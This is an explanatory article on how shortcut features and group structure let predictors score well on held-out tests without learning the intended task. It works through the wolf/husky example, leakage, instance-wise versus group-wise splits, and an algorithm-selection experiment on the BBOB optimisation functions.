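# Shortcut features in held-out evaluation: how a useless predictor can score well on unseen instances

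## What does a held-out test show, and what is a shortcut feature?

A held-out test is the standard way to measure how well a machine-learning system predicts. Developers collect cases with known answers, build the system on some of them and score it on the rest. A shortcut feature is a property of those cases that raises the score without helping the system do its intended job. For example, snow in the background of wolf photographs can distinguish wolves from dogs in one collection but fail to do so in another. An ordinary held-out test does not expose such a feature, because the test cases come from the same collection as the training cases and share its peculiarities.

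An *instance* is a single case, such as an image, a patient record, a query or an optimisation problem. Its *features* are the inputs that describe it, and its *label*, or target, is the answer to predict. A *predictor* is a rule that turns features into a guess at the label. A learning algorithm fits that rule to the *training data*, whose labels it may use. The *test data* are used only to score the rule once it is final. That score should be compared with a *baseline*, the score of a simple rule that takes no skill. If 56% of the statements in a collection are true, a lie detector with 56% accuracy does no better than always answering "true". When the task is to select among candidates, such as optimisation algorithms, the usual baseline is the *single best*, which always selects the candidate with the best average performance on the training data.

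### The assumption behind the score

Predictors are tested on unseen instances because memory alone is enough to get the seen ones right. A lookup table that stores every training instance with its label scores 100% on the training data but can't label a new instance. A predictor that also does well on unseen instances must have picked up some regularity that holds beyond the training data. Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which the field depends, and argues that it has worked. Models that rank high on ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark central to the 2010s boom in deep learning, tend to rank high on other datasets too, although their accuracies change between datasets.

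Inferring future performance from a test score assumes that the test instances relate to the training instances in the same way future cases will. Statisticians usually state this as the assumption that all instances are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one is a separate draw from the same source. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that if training and test data are i.i.d., every correlation in the training data reappears in the test data, and the test score is a reasonable estimate of how well the predictor generalises.

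A random split makes the test data resemble the training data, but it does not ensure that either resembles future cases. Within the benchmark, the accuracy estimate can be very precise. With 1,000 independent test instances and 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or just under one percentage point. More test instances from the same source would reduce that error further, but would not show whether the benchmark resembles future cases. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes a generalization inference, which concerns the expected error on the population that the benchmark samples, from an extrapolation inference, which goes from that population to other datasets and tasks. A shortcut makes the extrapolation inference fail even though the generalization inference still holds.

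### Core and shortcut features

The term "shortcut learning" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper lists earlier names for the problem, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. Its toy example is a small neural network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when location no longer matched category.

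At least three rules would have passed the first of those tests: one based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. As long as the test pictures keep the same arrangement as the training pictures, test scores cannot distinguish these rules. Most people would call shape the intended rule, but nothing in the training pictures indicates that.

Geirhos et al. (2020) define a shortcut by its results. It does well on i.i.d. test data but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found no agreed formal definition. They list this one alongside two others, which define a shortcut as a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, or as a feature that tiny, deliberate changes to the input can overturn. Their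 own proposal compares two features using a particular model's errors, so a feature can be a shortcut for one model but not for another.

For judging an evaluation it is more useful to have a definition that refers only to the data. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, supply one, as groundwork for experiments on choosing optimisation algorithms. They divide the input into a core part and a second part, which they call "spurious" and most others call the shortcut. Writing y for the target, the two parts must satisfy two conditions:

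- in training, P(y | core, shortcut) ≠ P(y | core)
- in deployment, P(y | core, shortcut) = P(y | core)

In the training data, a shortcut feature gives information about the target beyond what the core feature gives, but in deployment it adds none. Shortcut learning means that a predictor relies on the shortcut feature. The data can contain a shortcut feature that a given predictor does not use.

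As an invented example, suppose that wolves and huskies are equally common, and that the animal's shape indicates the correct species in 80% of photographs. In the benchmark, the background indicates it in 95%, with snow behind wolves and no snow behind huskies, and the two cues err independently for either animal. If a photograph shows a husky-like shape on snow, the shape alone gives a 20% chance that the animal is a wolf. In the benchmark, the snow raises the odds from 1:4 to 19:4, or a chance of 83%. In deployment, where snow is equally common behind both animals, the chance stays at 20%. The most accurate rule on the benchmark follows the background whenever the cues disagree, so its predictions are the same as if it used the background alone. It scores 95% on the benchmark and 50% in deployment, while a rule that uses only shape scores 80% in both.

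This also explains how a feature that is useless for the intended task can improve guesses about unseen instances. The snow carries information about the benchmark's labels in both the training and the held-out photographs, but that relationship does not hold in deployment. A feature unrelated to the test labels would, on average, add nothing to the score.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, makes the same distinction between benchmark risk and deployment risk, where risk means the expected rate of error. A held-out score estimates benchmark risk, but readers tend to take it as an estimate of deployment risk. In Verma's example, a popular collection of real and fake news, all 21,417 real articles come from a single news agency, and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A model can therefore identify the publisher from its house style, and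 the label from the publisher. Using a bigger model doesn't solve this problem. Because the collection does not pair true and false articles from the same publisher, no score computed on it can distinguish a rule about style from a rule about truth.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the intended use as well as the data. For a camera that will only ever photograph wolves in snow and huskies on grass, the background is a good cue. The second condition also requires exact equality. Cows stand on grass more often than on beaches, so grass remains somewhat informative in many uses and, under the strict definition, would not be a shortcut there. Verma's version is a matter of degree, with style far more informative in the benchmark than in deployment. This looser reading is often more realistic for real data.

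### The husky and the wolf

The snow example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced a method for explaining individual predictions. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

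Later papers often retell this as an accident. Petelin and Cenikj (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, write of early attempts that reached high accuracy, often above that of human experts, until explanation methods revealed the role of the snow. The original paper includes no comparison with experts, and the flaw was deliberate: "We trained this bad classifier intentionally". The researchers wanted to know whether people would notice. They showed ten predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who all had some training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background. After the students had seen which parts of each picture drove the prediction, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment clearly illustrates a shortcut but is not evidence of how often shortcuts arise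 unintentionally.

The same paper has a better example of this, in which nobody planted the shortcut. A standard classifier was trained on a well-known public dataset to tell messages in an atheism newsgroup from messages in a Christian one, and it scored 94.0% on held-out messages. One of the words it relied on was "Posting", part of the message header, which occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages on each subject, and the classifier scored 57.3% on these, where random guessing would score 50%. After people removed many of the words that would not generalise, a retrained classifier did worse on the held-out messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).

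The headers and names account for only part of the first classifier's 37-point fall. Web pages differ from newsgroup messages in other ways, and the cleaned version also fell by almost 20 points. But the order of the two classifiers reversed, so someone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse one. Rankings tend to carry over between datasets, as Hardt observes, but they can fail to when one classifier relies more on a shortcut than the other.

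### Overfitting, contamination and leakage

Overfitting is one of three other faults that make a predictor look better than it is. An overfitted predictor has fitted accidents of its training sample, which do not recur in the test data, so its held-out score drops. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) notes that the usual split into training, validation and test data readily detects overfitting, given enough i.i.d. instances. The split does not detect a shortcut, because the same pattern occurs throughout the benchmark.

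Contamination occurs when the training data contains test items, so that those items are not really held out. It is a pressing problem for language models, which learn from large parts of the internet. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four public base models (language models before any tuning to follow instructions) on 20 benchmarks. The testers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, then wrote out other test questions with their reference answers, including 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. When the testers marked every such item wrong, the model's average score fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four. Memorization may account for less than this drop, because the model might have solved some of the items without having seen them, or for more, because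 the testers counted only exact matches.

A shortcut needs no such exposure. New instances from the same source help to distinguish the two, because a shortcut still works on them and memorised answers do not. The distinction is not sharp, though. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) places cases on a scale from direct copies of test items to new items whose template is familiar from training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on items that matched a benchmark's test items in content but not in wording. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points on held-out items of the same benchmark, but the gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks. The models had learned something that behaves much like a shortcut, even though they learned it through contamination.

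Leakage, the broadest of these terms, covers any route by which training or evaluation gains information about test labels that would not be available in real use. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. By May 2024, the list on the paper's website had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish three families of leakage: failure to keep training and test data apart, use of illegitimate features, and test data from the wrong distribution. A patient's use of blood-pressure drugs, for example, is an illegitimate feature in a model meant to predict high blood pressure.

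Leakage and shortcuts can overlap, but either can occur without the other. A researcher who uses the whole dataset to choose features leaks information about the test labels, even if none of the features is a shortcut. A classifier can use the grass behind cows as a shortcut even if nobody mishandled the data.

Verma's news collection has several of these faults, some larger than others. A classifier that saw only each article's topic field made no errors because the real and fake articles shared no topic labels, which is leakage through an illegitimate feature. In an ordinary random split, 19.37% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. Without the topic field, the F1 score was still 0.9935 out of 1, and removing the duplicates and the news agency's name lowered it only to 0.9814. Verma attributes the high score that remained to house style. On an independent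 collection of short political statements, the same kinds of model ranked true and false statements barely better than chance, though the switch from full articles to single statements may explain part of this.

### Splitting by instance or by group

Whether a held-out test reveals a shortcut depends on how the researcher divides the data. For example, a researcher might have ten heart recordings from each of a clinic's 100 patients and want a predictor that can tell from a recording whether the patient has a certain disease. Each recording is an instance, and each patient's ten recordings form a *group*, a set of instances with a common origin.

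An *instance-wise split* assigns recordings to the training and test data at random, so nearly every patient has recordings in both. A *group-wise split* keeps each patient's recordings together, with, say, 80 patients for training and 20 for testing. With an instance-wise split, a predictor can do well by identifying the patient and repeating the diagnosis from that patient's training recordings. A group-wise split prevents this because the training data contains no diagnoses for the test patients.

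Kapoor and Narayanan count this kind of dependence between training and test data as leakage, unless the scientific claim is about cases that depend on the training data in the same way. They cite a study of tissue images that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested on patients who were already in the training set. *Beyond Perfect Scores* says that records in biomedical data are often nested like this, and that ordinary test results are then a questionable guide to generalisation.

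Under the definition above, a patient's identity is a shortcut if the clinic wants to screen new patients, because their identities add no useful information beyond the recording. If the clinic will keep monitoring the same 100 people, identity is legitimate information and the instance-wise split is a fair test. Researchers do not always agree on which situation their benchmark represents.

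## How can knowing only the group predict an unseen instance?

Recognising a patient and repeating the known answer also works when the target is a number, such as a blood-pressure reading. In that case, a short calculation gives the score.

### What a lookup table scores

Researchers often score numerical predictions with R², the coefficient of determination. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, define it by comparing two errors:

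R² = 1 − MSE / MST

MSE is the predictor's mean squared error, and MST is that of a null model that always predicts the average target. R² is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for the null model. On unseen data it has no lower limit, because a predictor's error can exceed the null model's by any amount.

To find out what group membership is worth, write each target as a sum:

target = overall mean + group effect + within-group variation

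The group effect is the same for every instance in a group and has variance B across groups. The within-group variation differs from instance to instance and has variance W. If the two are independent, the total variance is B + W. Statisticians call this setup a random-intercept model. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) use it in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* to explain why estimates of the group effects improve predictions for the groups in the training data but not for unrelated new groups.

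Now take a lookup table whose only input is the group's name. For each group it stores the mean target of n training instances, and it returns that mean for any new instance of the group. Under an instance-wise split, the overall mean and the group effect appear in both the prediction and the target, so they cancel. Two errors remain:

- The new instance has its own within-group variation, which the table cannot predict. This adds W to the expected squared error.
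- The n stored instances had such variation too, and averaging reduces it without removing it. This adds W/n.

The expected squared error is therefore W(1 + 1/n), and dividing it by the total variance gives

R² = 1 − W(1 + 1/n) / (B + W)

With B = 0.8, W = 0.2 and n = 10, the error is 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22 and the total variance is 1, so R² is 0.78. The table explains 78% of the variance among unseen instances, although it uses no information about them except their group. More training instances per group would hardly raise the score, because it cannot exceed B/(B + W), here 0.80.

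Much weaker group effects are enough to beat the null model. The table's R² is above zero whenever B is larger than W/n. With ten training instances per group, B only has to exceed about 9% of the total variance.

### What happens when the group is new

Suppose that there are 24 groups and the researcher keeps one of them out of the training data. The table has no entry for that group, so it falls back on the mean of the other 23. The held-out group's effect no longer cancels, and the mean of the 23 groups has some error of its own:

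expected squared error = (B + W) + (B + W/n)/23 = 1 + 0.82/23 ≈ 1.04

R² is now about −0.04. It is negative because B + W measures variance around the true overall mean, while the table has only an estimate of that mean. Hawinkel and colleagues estimate the null model's mean from the training data too. Under their definition, the fallback is the null model, so its R² is exactly zero.

Changing the denominator can change R² much more. If the researcher computes R² separately inside each held-out group, the denominator shrinks to roughly W, and the same predictions score about −4.2. A strongly negative R² under a group-wise split may therefore be due more to the denominator than to the predictor.

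Predicting the overall mean for a new group is also the cautious option. A predictor that instead matches the new group to the known group it most resembles will return that group's mean. If the two group effects are unrelated, its expected squared error is 2B + W(1 + 1/n) = 1.82, and its R² is −0.82.

Rabinowicz and Rosset derive a general formula for this kind of gap. They study cross-validation, in which the researcher holds out each part of the data in turn and averages the errors. For squared error and a predictor that is linear in the training targets, cross-validation understates the error in use by

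2 × (covariance of prediction and target in the test − the same covariance in use)

In the table, the covariance is B in the test, because the prediction and target share a group effect, and zero when the predictor returns an unrelated group's mean. The understatement is 2B = 1.6, the difference between 0.22 and 1.82. The formula assumes the predictor makes the same kind of prediction in both settings, so it does not cover a predictor that switches to the overall mean.

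Tanaka and colleagues saw a large drop of this kind in real data from BBOB, a standard set of 24 test functions for optimisation algorithms. Each function is a group, and its shifted, rotated or rescaled variants are the instances. Trained on 100 variants of every function and tested on ten others, one model reached an R² of 0.85 when predicting how often one algorithm would beat another. When they held out whole functions, the median R² was −0.16 or lower in every condition they tried. The drop alone doesn't prove that the models only recognised functions, since a model that had learned something real could also fail on an unfamiliar function.

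### Recognising a group without its name

Most benchmarks leave the group's name out of the features, but a predictor can often infer the group from the other features. Any statistic that varies more between groups than within them helps identify the group, even if it is unrelated to the task.

At evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, the curve x² has a median height of 0.25 and the curve |x| has a median height of 0.5. Mirroring a curve does not change its median height, and neither does stretching it vertically if the researcher then rescales all heights to run from 0 to 1. The median therefore shows which curve each variant came from. With a table of the best algorithm for each curve, a predictor can use the median to choose an algorithm without having learned why it works.

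Petelin and Cenikj used this idea to build features that, in their view, most practitioners would call useless for selecting an algorithm. They sampled points from each BBOB function and kept only the heights, not the locations. They multiplied the heights by a random number, applied a random transformation such as a sine, a square root or a logarithm, and summarised the result with a mean, a median, a standard deviation or a quantile. One such feature would be the median of sin(7y), where y is the height. They made 85 of these features, as many as in the standard feature set, and under an instance-wise split they came close to the standard set's performance. Petelin and Cenikj explain this by assuming that algorithms perform differently on different functions but somewhat alike on variants of the same one, which they call a mild assumption. In the terms used above, B is large relative to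 W.

A fingerprint doesn't have to carry much information. Telling 24 groups apart takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, so five reliable yes-or-no properties could be enough.

Properties that are unreliable individually can also identify the group if there are enough of them. Suppose a statistic is normally distributed within each of two groups, and the groups' averages are one within-group standard deviation apart. Assigning each instance to the group with the nearer average is then wrong 31% of the time. With k such statistics that vary independently within groups, the averages are √k standard deviations apart, by Pythagoras' theorem. With 36 statistics, the distance is 6 standard deviations and the error rate is 0.13%. If there are 23 other groups at that distance, the chance that an instance is nearer to any of their averages than to its own group's is at most about 3%. Real statistics overlap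 in what they measure, so a predictor would need more of them, but a recipe like Petelin and Cenikj's can produce any number.

Renau, Dreo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable Exploratory Landscape Analysis*, measured how few statistics are needed to identify the BBOB functions. They used five variants of each function, with samples of every variant in both the training and the test data. Using a single statistic, the intercept of a straight-line fit, a decision tree identified the right function in 45% or 62% of cases, depending on the number of dimensions. Guessing would give about 4%. Every set of two or more statistics they tested reached a median accuracy above 98%. Having the same variants in the training and test data somewhat inflates that figure. When they left out a whole variant, accuracy fell, by more for some variants than for others.

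A predictor can score well even if it sometimes misidentifies the group. In the worked example, suppose a predictor identifies the right group 90% of the time and otherwise returns the mean of an unrelated group. Its expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 1.82 = 0.38, for an R² of 0.62. It would match the null model if it identified the right group about 51% of the time.

Data can also reveal which person it came from. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on an instance-wise split of movement recordings identified the individual participants with 100% accuracy. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, show that recognizing people can be enough to score well on a diagnostic task. They took 13 voice features from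 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease, with at least 100 recordings per person. Then they reassigned the diagnoses at random, giving all of one person's recordings the same label, so the labels no longer reflected who had the disease. Under an instance-wise split, the typical AUC was still about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

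### Four walkers

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A researcher wants to diagnose Parkinson's disease from walking speed and has ten records from each of four people. Each person's speed is the same in all ten of their records. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2.

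Under an instance-wise split, the researcher might hold out one record of the fast healthy walker. The training data still holds nine records at exactly 1.0, all labelled healthy, so the predictor correctly predicts "healthy". It also gets the slow healthy walker right, because nobody else walks at 0.4. The same goes for both patients, so accuracy is 100%.

Under a group-wise split, the researcher holds out all ten records of one person and has to diagnose that person from the other three. Suppose that the rule places a cut-off halfway between the average speeds of the healthy people and the patients in the training data, and diagnoses Parkinson's in anyone slower:

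- Without the healthy walker at 1.0, both averages are 0.4 and so is the cut-off. The rule answers "healthy", which is right.
- Without the healthy walker at 0.4, the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and the cut-off is 0.7. The rule answers "Parkinson's", which is wrong.
- Without the patient at 0.6, the averages are 0.7 and 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.45. The rule answers "healthy", which is wrong.
- Without the patient at 0.2, the averages are 0.7 and 0.6 and the cut-off is 0.65. The rule answers "Parkinson's", which is right.

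Accuracy is 50%, which matches the "roughly 50%" that Saeb and colleagues give. A better result is unlikely with these four people, because slowness is at best a weak sign of the disease among them.

The comparison also depends on the rule. A single cut-off cannot reach 100% under either split, because healthy people and patients alternate along the speed scale. To reach 100%, the predictor needs a more flexible rule, such as copying the label of the training record with the nearest speed. Under a group-wise split, that rule gets all four people wrong, because the other person nearest in speed always has the opposite diagnosis.

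| Rule | Accuracy, instance-wise split | Accuracy, group-wise split |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off halfway between the averages | 50% | 50% |
| Label of the nearest training record | 100% | 0% |

The 0% occurs because these four speeds alternate, which would rarely happen in a larger sample. But someone choosing between the two rules by their instance-wise scores would pick the one that only recognises people.

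### What makes the effect large or small

The lookup formula accounts for the share of variance between groups and the number of training instances per group. The table shows R² under an instance-wise split when the total variance is 1.

| Variance between groups (B) | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.60 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

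How well the group predicts an unseen instance depends mostly on how similar the targets within the group are. Extra instances from the group help a lot when each one is a noisy estimate of the group's mean, but they soon stop helping when each one is already a good estimate.

The number of groups is not in the formula because the table is given the group's name. The number matters when a predictor has to identify groups by their fingerprints, since more groups in the same range of feature values are harder to tell apart. Saeb and colleagues simulated between 4 and 32 people, half of them ill, with 100 records each. When there were few people, larger differences between individuals left the instance-wise error low but sharply raised the group-wise error. They then tested the trained classifiers on ten more simulated people. The group-wise estimate was close to the error on these new people,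 while the instance-wise estimate was much too low. The gap between the two estimates narrowed as the number of people grew, but had not closed at 32.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues found the same trend in real recordings. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUC moved towards 0.5 as the number of people rose from 22 to 42 and then 240. But the minimum number of recordings per person also fell, to 50 for the sample of 42 and 10 for the sample of 240, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding people. In a separate analysis, the classifier tended to identify people better when it was trained on a larger share of the recordings.

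A learner can exploit all of this if it is flexible enough. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), a published exchange whose contributors also dispute the remedy, Saeb's team argues that in a small sample a learner could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. It accepts that the bias would vanish if the learner could not represent the differences between people, but says that it has never seen such a case in years of work with biomedical data.

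If B is zero, the group's mean doesn't help, and the table does slightly worse than the null model. Recognising the group can still help in another way. Saeb and colleagues also analysed smartphone recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and climbing and descending stairs. Each person did all six activities in roughly equal amounts, so knowing only a person's name barely helps predict the activity in a given recording. Yet the error under an instance-wise split was about 2%, even with only two people in the data. Under a group-wise split, it ranged from 27% with two people to about 7% with 30. A likely reason is that the instance-wise split left examples of how each test person performs each activity in the training data, an advantage that a table of names and averages would not have revealed.

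For a clinic that keeps monitoring the same patients, the effect is not a bias. Rabinowicz and Rosset prove, for squared error, that cross-validation is unbiased when the held-out instances relate to the training data in the same way that future cases will. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extend the theorem to any measure of error, and so to classification and neural networks. Correlation within a dataset therefore doesn't by itself make an instance-wise score wrong. The score of 0.78 is accurate for new instances of the same groups, and the score of −0.04 is accurate for a new group.

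Some uses fall between these two cases. Yuval and Rosset consider repeated measurements of the same people on different days, where each person and each day has its own effect. A predictor of a known person's result on a future day can use the person's effect but not the day's. An instance-wise split would let it use both effects, and a split by person would prevent it from using the person's effect. Holding out whole days while keeping every person in the training data comes closest to the intended use.

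## What happened when useless features were tested in algorithm selection?

Algorithm selection is the task of predicting which of several algorithms will do best on a particular instance of a problem. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) report in *Automated Algorithm Selection* that different algorithms do best on different instances of practically every computational problem that researchers have studied intensely. They judge a selector by how much it closes the gap between the single algorithm that does best overall and an *oracle*, an unattainable selector that always picks the best algorithm for each instance. Leading selectors have closed between 25% and 96% of that gap on combinatorial problems such as planning and scheduling.

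Petelin and Cenikj worked on a different kind of problem, continuous black-box optimisation, where the aim is to find the lowest point of a function whose formula is unknown. An optimiser can only pick a point, see the function's value there and use it to choose the next point.

### Landscape features and the BBOB functions

Without a formula, a selector needs some other description of the function. The usual method, exploratory landscape analysis, takes the heights at a scattered sample of points and summarises them in numbers called landscape features. Some measure how well a flat or bowl-shaped surface fits the sample. Others measure how closely the lowest points cluster, or how the heights are distributed. *A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (Cenikj, Nikolikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular software package offers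 343 such features.

Most research on these features uses BBOB, the suite of 24 test functions from the previous section. BBOB is part of the COCO (Comparing Continuous Optimizers) benchmarking platform. Its simplest function, the sphere, is a round bowl, while others have long curved valleys or many local dips where an optimiser can get stuck. An optimiser that does well on one instance only because the lowest point is in the middle will fail on shifted copies of that function.

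COCO's designers meant it for comparing optimisers, and the copies are useful for that. When researchers adopted it for testing selectors, the copies of each function formed a group. In *BBOB Instance Analysis*, Long, Vermetten and colleagues (2022) examined 500 instances of each function and found that most had similar landscape features and formed a tight cluster. The copies are not perfectly equivalent, though. Shifting even the simple sphere function changes many of its features, because the sample always comes from the same bounded region. Long and colleagues also ran eight optimisers 50 times on every instance in five dimensions, and only random search performed almost the same on all copies of a function.

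### The experiment

Petelin and Cenikj used the first 15 instances of each function in five dimensions, 360 instances in all. They tested five optimisers: a genetic algorithm, differential evolution, particle swarm optimisation, an evolution strategy and CMA-ES, a more elaborate evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its search to the function. They ran each optimiser 30 times on each instance (100 times, according to another part of the paper), with up to 5,000 function evaluations per run, and ranked the five by the lowest function value found. The task was to predict each optimiser's average rank on each instance.

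To compute features, they sampled 1,250 points from each instance and rescaled the heights to run from 0 to 1. This prevents a predictor from recognising a function by the size of its values, a problem they study in a separate experiment. They then compared three sets of features:

- 85 standard landscape features
- 85 deliberately uninformative features
- a single feature, the name of the function that the instance came from

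The uninformative features, described in the previous section, multiply the sampled heights by a number, transform them and summarise the result. For each feature, Petelin and Cenikj randomly chose one of ten multipliers, one of seven transformations and one of seven summaries, then used that combination on every instance.

For example, suppose a sample has only four heights, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the random draw gives a multiplier of 3, a square root and a mean. The multiplied heights are 0, 0.6, 1.5 and 3. Their square roots are 0, 0.77, 1.22 and 1.73, and the feature is the mean of these, 0.93.

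They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on each feature set to predict the five ranks. They also added two baselines that use no features. One put the optimisers in random order. The other, the ranking equivalent of the single best, always predicted each optimiser's mean rank in the training data.

### Counting pairs in the wrong order

Petelin and Cenikj scored each predicted ranking by its *pairwise ranking error*:

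pairwise ranking error = pairs of optimisers in the wrong order / all pairs

Five optimisers form ten pairs. If the true order is A, B, C, D, E and the prediction is B, A, C, D, E, only the pair A and B is in the wrong order, so the error is 0.1. A perfect ranking scores 0, a random one averages 0.5 and a fully reversed one scores 1. A predicted tie counts as wrong unless the two optimisers actually tied.

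This error measures the quality of the whole ranking, not just the first choice. The prediction B, A, C, D, E has an error of only 0.1 but selects the wrong optimiser, while A, E, D, C, B selects the right one despite getting six of the ten pairs wrong, which is worse than random. The error also doesn't account for how much worse a wrongly chosen optimiser would perform, or for the 1,250 sampled points, which are equal to a quarter of an optimiser's budget. The results below therefore show how well each model ranked the optimisers, but not how much a user would gain by following its first choice.

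### The function's name beat the landscape features

Petelin and Cenikj first used an instance-wise split, which this field calls leave-instance-out. The errors, all approximate, were:

| Model | Pairwise ranking error | Wrong pairs out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5 | 5 |
| Mean ranks | 0.3 | 3 |
| Uninformative features | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Landscape features | 0.10 | 1 |
| Name of the function | 0.05 | 0.5 |

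The standard features removed 0.20 of the 0.30 error left by the mean ranks, and the uninformative features removed 0.17, or 85% as much. If a researcher had invented the uninformative features and tested them only against the mean ranks, the result would have looked impressive enough to publish.

The model given only the function's name had the lowest error. It is the ranking version of the lookup table in the previous section, and its low error shows that the five optimisers rank in nearly the same order on all copies of a function. Some error remains because the copies differ slightly and because average ranks from a limited number of runs are noisy.

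Petelin and Cenikj also trained models on one feature at a time, from either set. They report, without giving figures, that the features that best identified the function also tended to give the lowest ranking error. This fits their explanation that the models recognised functions. However, a feature that captures something important about a landscape would probably also help to distinguish functions, so the pattern would appear even if the models were using landscape properties rather than recognising functions.

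They then switched to a group-wise split, called leave-problem-out, typically training on 23 functions and testing on the remaining one. All the models except the random one now performed about equally well. The model given only the function's name was bound to lose its advantage because, like the lookup table with a new group, it had no training data for the name it was tested on. But the standard landscape features lost their advantage too, and did no better than predicting the mean ranks.

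### Are statistics of heights really uninformative?

The comparison between the two large feature sets relies on Petelin and Cenikj's judgement that their own features are useless for algorithm selection, but the literature gives some reason to doubt that judgement. Statistics of heights alone are standard features in the field. According to Kerschke and colleagues, one of the six feature groups in the 2011 paper that introduced exploratory landscape analysis described the distribution of heights. A survey by Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues lists the features in that group as the skewness, the kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) and the number of peaks. Researchers in the 1990s had already proposed using the density of states, which describes how common each height is, to distinguish easy problems from hard ones.

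There is also a good argument on the other side. As Tanaka and colleagues explain, CMA-ES uses only the order of the heights, so stretching some heights and compressing others without changing their order doesn't affect its search. The other four optimisers, in their textbook forms, also only compare one solution with another. If a hard function and an easy one both have no flat regions, the hard function's heights can be stretched, without changing their order, until they have the same distribution as the easy one's. The hard function would still be just as hard for the five optimisers, but no statistic of heights alone could tell the two functions apart.

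Heights without locations therefore can't determine how these optimisers will rank. They could still be correlated with the ranking, because the functions people want to optimise have not been stretched arbitrarily. For example, functions with many local dips might tend to have a characteristic distribution of heights. This experiment doesn't settle whether such a correlation exists beyond the 24 BBOB functions. When whole functions were held out, neither the uninformative features nor the standard ones did better than the mean ranks.

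The result for the function's name avoids this difficulty. A name contains no information about the landscape of a function that the model wasn't trained on, yet using it gave half the error of the 85 standard features. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a model can achieve a low error under an instance-wise split without learning anything about landscapes.

### Does the tie discredit the standard features?

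The tie could mean that landscape features contain nothing useful for choosing an optimiser, or that 23 functions are too few to learn from. The training data held 345 instances, but if copies of a function have almost the same features and ranking, a model has closer to 23 examples of how a landscape affects the ranking. With 85 features, it can find many rules that fit 23 examples by chance.

The test is also imprecise because it covers only 24 functions. Suppose the difference in error between two models has a standard deviation of 0.15 across functions. The average difference then has a standard error of 0.15/√24, or about 0.03. That is as large as the standard features' lead over the uninformative ones under the instance-wise split, so the test could easily miss a real advantage of that size.

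Petelin and Cenikj consider COCO poorly suited to the group-wise split because its functions are too few and too dissimilar. They also say that landscape features remain "perfectly valid" and that the problem is how researchers evaluate them.

In *Impact of Training Instance Selection on Automated Algorithm Selection Models*, Dietrich, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on whether more functions would help. They generated 11,800 new two-dimensional functions as weighted mixtures of the BBOB functions, and trained selectors to choose among seven optimisers using 29 landscape features. They measured how much of the gap between the single best optimiser and the oracle each selector closed on functions outside its training set, nearly all of which were mixtures. They identified the single best optimiser in hindsight, by its average over the set of problems.

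| Training data | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 24 BBOB functions, one instance each | −174% |
| 24 BBOB functions, five instances each | −168% |
| 24 random functions, nearly all mixtures | 4% |
| 120 random functions | 22% |
| 3,600 random functions | 46% |

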